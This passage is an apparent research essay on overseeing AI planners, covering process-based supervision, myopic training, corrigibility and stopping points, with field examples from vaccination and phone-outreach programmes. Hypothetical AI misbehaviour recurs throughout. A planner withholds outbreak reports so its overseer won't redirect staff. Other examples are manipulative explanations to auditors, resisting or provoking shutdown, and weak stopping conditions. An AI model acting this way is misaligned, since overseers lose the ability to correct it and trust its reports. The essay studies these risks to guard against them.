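In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes examines a version of this training that he learned from Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI years before. One of MONA's creators later confirmed that it was the same idea as MONA. In Byrnes's example, someone asks an AI how to make cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. The AI prints a step, such as listing the technical approaches, then thinks and prints another. Each printed step is the outcome of thinking that nobody sees, though the steps look like the AI's working process. In Karnofsky's version, the AI could brainstorm in private for five hours, with no contact with people or the internet, before proposing an email. Auditors rate a random sample of proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking since the previous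 proposal.

Byrnes agrees that this solves one problem. In ordinary training, an AI might improperly gain a little money or influence, do better at its task as a result, and be rewarded. Over time it could learn to do this more boldly and hide it better. Training that never uses what happens after a proposal takes effect can't reward that behaviour. Byrnes still expects the AI's explanations to become manipulative, and even false where auditors can't check them, but considers this much less dangerous.

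### What the overseer can't appreciate

Byrnes's stronger objection is that such an AI might achieve very little. He compares it to an employee who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that the boss will then judge only that email. The employee cares about the email's effects only to the extent that the boss can predict them.

In another of his examples, an AI is designing an airplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. This might be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. Since the AI doesn't care whether the airplane flies, Byrnes argues that the auditor must be able to pick the useful proposal from a thousand or a million similar ones. The auditor would then have to supply about 10 or 20 bits of selection at every step.

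Requests for information are especially hard to judge. The health planner might ask how many refrigerators work when it already knows, because auditors like careful planners. It might also leave out a question it needs answered because the auditors would think it pointless. Training rewards it for asking whatever the auditors think would help, whether or not the answer would help it plan.

I think Byrnes is right that the planner's knowledge is wasted whenever auditors can't recognise its value. But a planner based on a language model has learned from a lot of human planning, so its proposals are fairly sensible from the start and its auditors don't have to do all the selecting. In the programming and loan experiments, fairly crude ratings were enough to improve real performance. Byrnes says his conclusions depend on his expectation that advanced AI will learn more like a human brain, and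 may not apply to language models.

An overseer can also train an AI to do better than the overseer would. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an expert who can accurately state how well things would go if the AI took a given step and the expert then took over. An AI that always takes the step with the highest such value does at least as well as the expert. They measure success by the task's own reward, so the proof doesn't guarantee good outcomes if that reward is wrong.

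The MONA paper acknowledges that its method might never have taught the Go program AlphaGo to play "Move 37" against the champion Lee Sedol, because strong players at first took the move for a mistake. Filan, who follows computer Go, replied on AXRP that Lee thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, so a strong enough overseer might have approved it. He suggested training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass that player. This would be a useful experiment because Go has a clear winner, so researchers could measure how much playing strength MONA gives up without relying on opinion.

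Lindner was optimistic about AI research assistants, because he finds it much easier to recognise a good research proposal than to think of one. The results of Si and colleagues count against this, since experts' early ratings of research ideas hardly predicted which ones would work.

### Short tasks and long aims

Byrnes also doubts that one-step training keeps a system from caring about the future. The head of the office cares about coverage in month twenty-four, so a planner has to think about the future to predict her ratings. If it comes to want high coverage for its own sake, it will usually propose things she likes, and training will reinforce the desire along with the proposals.

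Byrnes concedes that one-step training would discourage a planner from ever accepting a lower rating in return for something later. He worries that a capable planner might meet a situation unlike any in its training, where its goals no longer match what earns approval, and do something irreversible before anyone could correct it. Karnofsky thought this noticeably less likely than harm from an AI whose training had directly rewarded unintended results. That comparison seems reasonable, but it means one-step training reduces the danger without ruling it out.

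In their 2021 debate, Ngo suggested using the training tasks to limit how far ahead a system can work. He imagined a system that had learned to do scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might analyse the data extremely well but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing had trained its long-term memory. Developers could encourage this by choosing tasks in which a long attention span doesn't help.

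Yudkowsky already counted limiting a system's attention among the obvious ways to reduce danger, but he didn't think all such measures together would make it safe. A system can still learn about the past from traces in the data it sees or in its internal state. The health planner might forget last month's reasoning and then read its own notes in the office's files. Yudkowsky also pointed out that abilities can extend beyond the training tasks. By his recollection, the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens and could then handle about 4,000. He wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold increase. Ngo would have been a little surprised, but assumed it would happen eventually.

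Yudkowsky also asked what people would do with an intelligence they had weakened in this way. The health office could use a planner that forgets everything after a week to propose next month's clinics, if the staff kept the records and told it what had happened. But companies now sell assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities, which gives developers a commercial reason to train systems for longer tasks.

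## Who corrects the course while the plan is carried out

The health office's forty-page plan can't give separate instructions for everything that might happen. Even if the staff review the campaign only once a quarter, and each time find coverage ahead of schedule, on schedule or behind, the eight reviews can turn out in 3⁸ = 6,561 ways. Forty pages have room for about 12 characters of instructions for each of these, enough for "send a team". The plan would also need to distinguish more than three findings, since coverage may be behind because of a flood, a rumour or a broken refrigerator, and each needs a different response.

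A plan can get around this by including general rules for correction or by leaving corrections to the staff, or the planner can rewrite the plan as results arrive. Real campaigns usually mix these arrangements, but the steering comes from the plan's rules in the first, the staff in the second, and the planner in the third.

### One rumour in four villages

Suppose that at the nine-month review four villages are still below 85%, because parents there have heard that the vaccine makes girls infertile.

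A plan might send a mobile team to any village where vaccination is below 85%. This rule can replace thousands of branches because it depends only on the latest figure, not on how the village got there. For the same reason, it treats a village that distrusts the vaccine like one cut off by a flood, and when the team reaches the distrustful village, most of the parents refuse. Most of the steering is in the document because it determines what the staff measure, what counts as being off course and what they do about it, and another team of competent nurses would do much the same.

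The planner might instead have written a single line on reviews, asking the staff to find out why children in the worst villages are missing their vaccinations and to fix the problem. A nurse asks around, hears the rumour, and persuades a midwife the villagers trust to talk to the mothers. The planner chose the goal and got the staff to hold meetings, but the nurse worked out the correction. If the office had sent someone less curious, vaccination rates in the four villages might not have improved.

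If the planner rewrites the plan each quarter, it has to write only eight sets of instructions, because only one of the 6,561 sequences will happen. The planner and the staff now share the steering, which depends on what they tell each other. If the staff send only coverage figures, the planner can't learn about the rumour and may well order another mobile team. If they also pass on what the parents said, the planner may suggest the midwife. The nurse does some of the steering by deciding what to report, and the planner does some by deciding what to ask.

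### Whether the loop is itself a plan

In his notes on the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares admitted that people should perhaps imagine a system that replans as events unfold, instead of one finished document. He thought replanning was easier, since the system only needs to adjust for problems that are beginning to appear. But he still used the word "plan" for a loop in which an AI and humans keep replanning together, and he expected such a loop to be consequentialist if it works.

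He is right about the loop as a whole. If a district ends up near 95% despite floods and rumours, something is steering it there. But a health office that has never used an AI and meets every quarter to deal with whatever has gone wrong is also a plan in this sense. Calling the loop a plan therefore doesn't show that the AI's share of the steering is dangerous, or even large, because that depends on what the people in the loop do.

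The nurses may merely pass things on, carrying out each set of instructions exactly, typing in the results and waiting for the next set. Soares's reply then applies fully, because they are in the same position as the person who retypes a DNA sequence into an email, and the AI steers the district almost as directly as if it employed them.

The staff may also choose among the planner's proposals. Suppose the planner drafts 3,000 versions of the next quarter's instructions and shows the staff the best three. The planner has applied about 10 bits of selection, and the staff's choice adds at most 1.6. Over eight quarters, that makes about 80 bits for the planner and 13 for the staff. The staff can choose any of 6,561 sequences of instructions for the campaign, but every sequence consists of steps that the planner ranked highly.

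People gain more influence by setting each intermediate aim. In month nine the head of the office might ask for a way to get the four villages to 85% without threatening anyone, and in month twelve for a way to keep vaccine cold through the summer. If cholera breaks out, she can ask for help with that instead. The planner may still do most of the selecting, but she decides what it selects for. She loses this influence if she asks the planner each quarter what to aim for next and always agrees, because she is then passing on its instructions again.

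The power to stop the campaign protects the district if the staff notice a problem in time and can manage without the rest of it, but doesn't help them find a better course.

Ngo had been more hopeful about people and AI working together. He thought less general AI systems might achieve considerably more if people filled in the gaps. He drew an analogy with evolution, which has great difficulty producing some things that are trivial for a human engineer, such as a spinning wheel. Animals that evolved with a little human help might therefore end up very different from animals that evolved alone.

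The nurse who heard the rumour filled such a gap. With her help, the office could succeed using a planner that is good at timetables but knows nothing about rumours. Whether this also makes the office safer depends on which gaps people fill. If the staff supply the understanding of parents, the planner doesn't need it, and a planner that doesn't understand people is poorly equipped to manipulate them. The staff's help offers little protection if they supply only labour and transport, because the planner then needs all the understanding itself.

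### Phone calls in India

Some health programmes already let software direct part of their work. *Deploying ADVISER* (Kehinde, Abdul and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that allocated help with vaccination among more than 13,000 families in the Nigerian state of Oyo. It chose the allocation that would maximise the total probability of successful vaccination.

More evidence about a repeated exchange comes from India, where the nonprofit ARMMAN sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can call to encourage them to keep listening, but have time to call only a small share. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports on five years of work on SAHELI, an AI system that chooses whom to call.

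SAHELI counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It estimates each woman's chance of being engaged the following week with and without a call from a health worker. It then ranks the women by how much a call now would add to their listening over the long run. An app divides the top of the list among the health workers, who make the calls. The database records who listened afterwards, and the system uses that data for later lists.

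In one trial, the researchers randomly divided 9,000 women into three equal groups. For six weeks, health workers called 300 women a week in each of two groups, choosing them from lists made by a different version of the system for each group. The third group got no calls. Verma and colleagues measured how far engagement fell below its starting level each week and added up the drops. Compared with no calls, the total was 31% smaller with one version and 10% smaller with the other.

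Since both groups received the same number of calls, the difference came from which women were called. The developers trained the weaker version to predict engagement as accurately as possible. They selected the better one by outcome, training it to make whatever predictions led to lists that would have increased listening, judging by past records. Verma and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate model is worth having if it leads to better decisions.

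The size of the gain is uncertain. The approach that reduced the drop by 10% here had reduced it by 32% in an earlier seven-week trial with 23,003 women. Calling women in rotation reduced it by only 5% in that earlier trial, although chance could produce a gap that large between the two approaches about one time in ten.

More listening doesn't necessarily mean better health, so ARMMAN and the researchers also surveyed women after they gave birth (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, *Beyond Listenership*, 2025). In this trial's 11 weekly rounds in early 2024, the system selected 4,495 women for calls, and 3,469 answered. In the first two of three monthly intakes, 30.6% of the women who had taken a call said they were still taking calcium pills, compared with 24.4% of similar women who got no call. The researchers found no significant effect in the third intake, whose members were already listening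 more.

This is weaker evidence than the listening data. With 23 survey questions, chance alone would produce about one difference as significant as the one for calcium. The comparison also left out women who were selected for a health worker's call but didn't answer it, and couldn't leave out their counterparts in the control group. Women who pick up the phone may take better care of their health anyway.

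Steering in this programme is split between SAHELI, which selects the women to call; health workers, who decide what to say; and ARMMAN, which sets the aim and the number of calls. In the 2024 trial, ARMMAN allowed only one call per woman because it didn't want workers to keep calling women whose listening hadn't changed. The results support Ngo's point, since a system with little more than a few probabilities for each woman was useful to people who knew how to talk to her.

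### Five rounds in a laboratory

People contributed less judgement in an experiment described in OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). The language model GPT-5 tried to improve molecular cloning, a standard way of copying DNA in which enzymes join pieces of DNA together and bacteria then take up the result and multiply it.

In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten ways of joining the pieces. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and uploaded the data, and the best results went into the instructions for the next round. There were five rounds and 44 reactions. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave no advice, and they postponed reactions that needed supplies the laboratory didn't have.

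The final procedure produced 79 times as many verified copies as the standard one from the same amount of DNA. Most of that gain came from a single batch of 13 proposals for getting DNA into the bacteria, which led to a 36-fold improvement. In the winning method, the scientists spun the cells down and removed half the liquid before adding the DNA. The repeated rounds contributed less, leading to a joining method that was 2.6 times as efficient.

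Real results can mislead a planner too. When the scientists retested the eight best joining reactions, many did worse than before. OpenAI suggests that one lucky measurement could lead to many similar proposals in later rounds. The reaction that did best on retesting came from the fifth round, and it did as well as it had the first time.

The experiment also directly tested how much the people carrying out the instructions mattered. A robot following the best procedure from the first round improved on the standard method 2.13-fold, compared with 2.39-fold when people did the work. The robot grew only about a tenth as many colonies as people did with either method, so human skill still affected the yield, but the advantage of the new procedure hardly depended on who followed it. The people steered beforehand, by choosing a harmless test system, deciding what to measure and ruling out certain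 ingredients.

### The laser and the change of mind

An AI that stays involved while its plan is carried out can respond when people try to change course, so Soares's comparison of a plan with a laser fully applies to it. Shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goal is like redirecting the beam with mirrors. We want the plan to overcome every disturbance except these two. Soares considered this a very unnatural thing to ask.

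Even a simple written rule can undo a decision by the person in charge. Suppose the health office's plan requires replacements within a week whenever a clinic has fewer than three nurses. This is useful when nurses catch flu. But in month twelve, the head of the office moves some of them to fight a cholera outbreak. Her deputy, following the plan, moves them back, because the rule depends only on how many nurses are at the clinic and not on why they left.

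She can overrule her deputy, and the planner could have written an exception for her orders. But she might also express a change of mind by cutting the travel budget, or the district council might cut it instead, and the planner would have to foresee each possibility. Nurses who use their own judgement to correct the course handle this much better, since they can tell an order from an accident.

The problem is worse if the planner rewrites the plan every quarter and chooses its advice to maximize coverage in month twenty-four. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the head of the office will move the nurses, which would cut the chance of reaching 95% coverage from 0.70 to 0.10. The overall chance is then 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.52. If the planner leaves the first cholera cases out of its quarterly summary, the chance that she moves the nurses might fall to 10%, which raises the chance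 of success to 0.64. The planner would leave the cases out because, like allowing for late deliveries, this makes success more likely. One-step training on her ratings would remove this particular incentive.

Yudkowsky thought the analogy explained why accepting correction works against powerful planning, and why developers can't simply add it as a separate property. He recalled a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days trying to describe a system that would let people shut it down without steering them into doing so, and every proposal failed.

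The health office illustrates why both halves are needed. If the planner scores 0 whenever someone stops the campaign, it gains by preventing a stop. If developers fix this by scoring a stopped campaign 1, the planner does best by alarming the head of the office until she stops the campaign.

A few days at a workshop can't show that no solution exists, and Soares said Yudkowsky considers such properties hard to get by default but not impossible. Yudkowsky dismissed published solutions as failing to scale to powerful agents. He parodied them as experiments on a system that can't imagine situations it has never seen, and so never learns to avoid being shut down. That is a fair objection if someone offers the result as a solution for very capable planners. But it also suggests that people can stop a sufficiently limited system without it resisting. For example, SAHELI ranks women for phone calls,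 and nothing in its calculations represents ARMMAN's power to end the project.

Soares guessed that Ngo would take the argument as a reason to get by without lasers, and doubted that anyone could save the world without them. But a vaccination campaign with capable nurses requires much less of its planner than saving the world does.

### Stopping points

The office could require every plan to include stopping points. For example, the campaign might end at months six, twelve and eighteen unless the head of the office signs an order to continue. The plan then allows for her to change her mind. If she has doubts, she can end the campaign by not signing, and nobody has to argue for a halt.

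How much this helps depends on what happens before each stopping point. If the office has rented its extra clinics by the month, it can stop in month six at little cost. If it has closed the morning clinics by then and dismissed their staff, stopping leaves families with less than they had at the start. For a stopping point to be useful, the plan needs to describe the state the district would be in if the campaign ended there, and to put off any step that would leave the district much worse off.

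The head of the office also needs good evidence when she decides. Suppose the plan has her look at the register, which shows 91%, when an independent survey would have found 78%. She will sign without correcting anything. Someone outside the plan should choose what evidence she sees.

A planner that selects for coverage also has a reason to choose weak stopping conditions. Suppose a strict condition would end the campaign in 20% of possible futures, and in half of those the campaign would otherwise have recovered and reached 95% coverage. The condition lowers the plan's chance of reaching 95% by ten percentage points. A condition that ends the campaign if coverage falls below 60%, in a district that started at 70%, barely lowers that chance and still meets the office's requirement. People should therefore write the conditions themselves before the planner starts selecting. The planner then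 has to work within them, as SAHELI worked within ARMMAN's limit of one call per woman.

These precautions answer most of the laser objection for a printed plan, which can't react if an order goes unsigned. They answer less of it for a planner that writes the quarterly summaries and chooses them for their effect on final coverage, because that planner can also influence whether orders are signed.

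Scheduled stopping points also don't cover a change of mind in month eight. If the plan is just a printed document, the staff can put it away. But if the office has let the planner send the reminders and book the clinics, somebody has to be able to take over both jobs the next morning.
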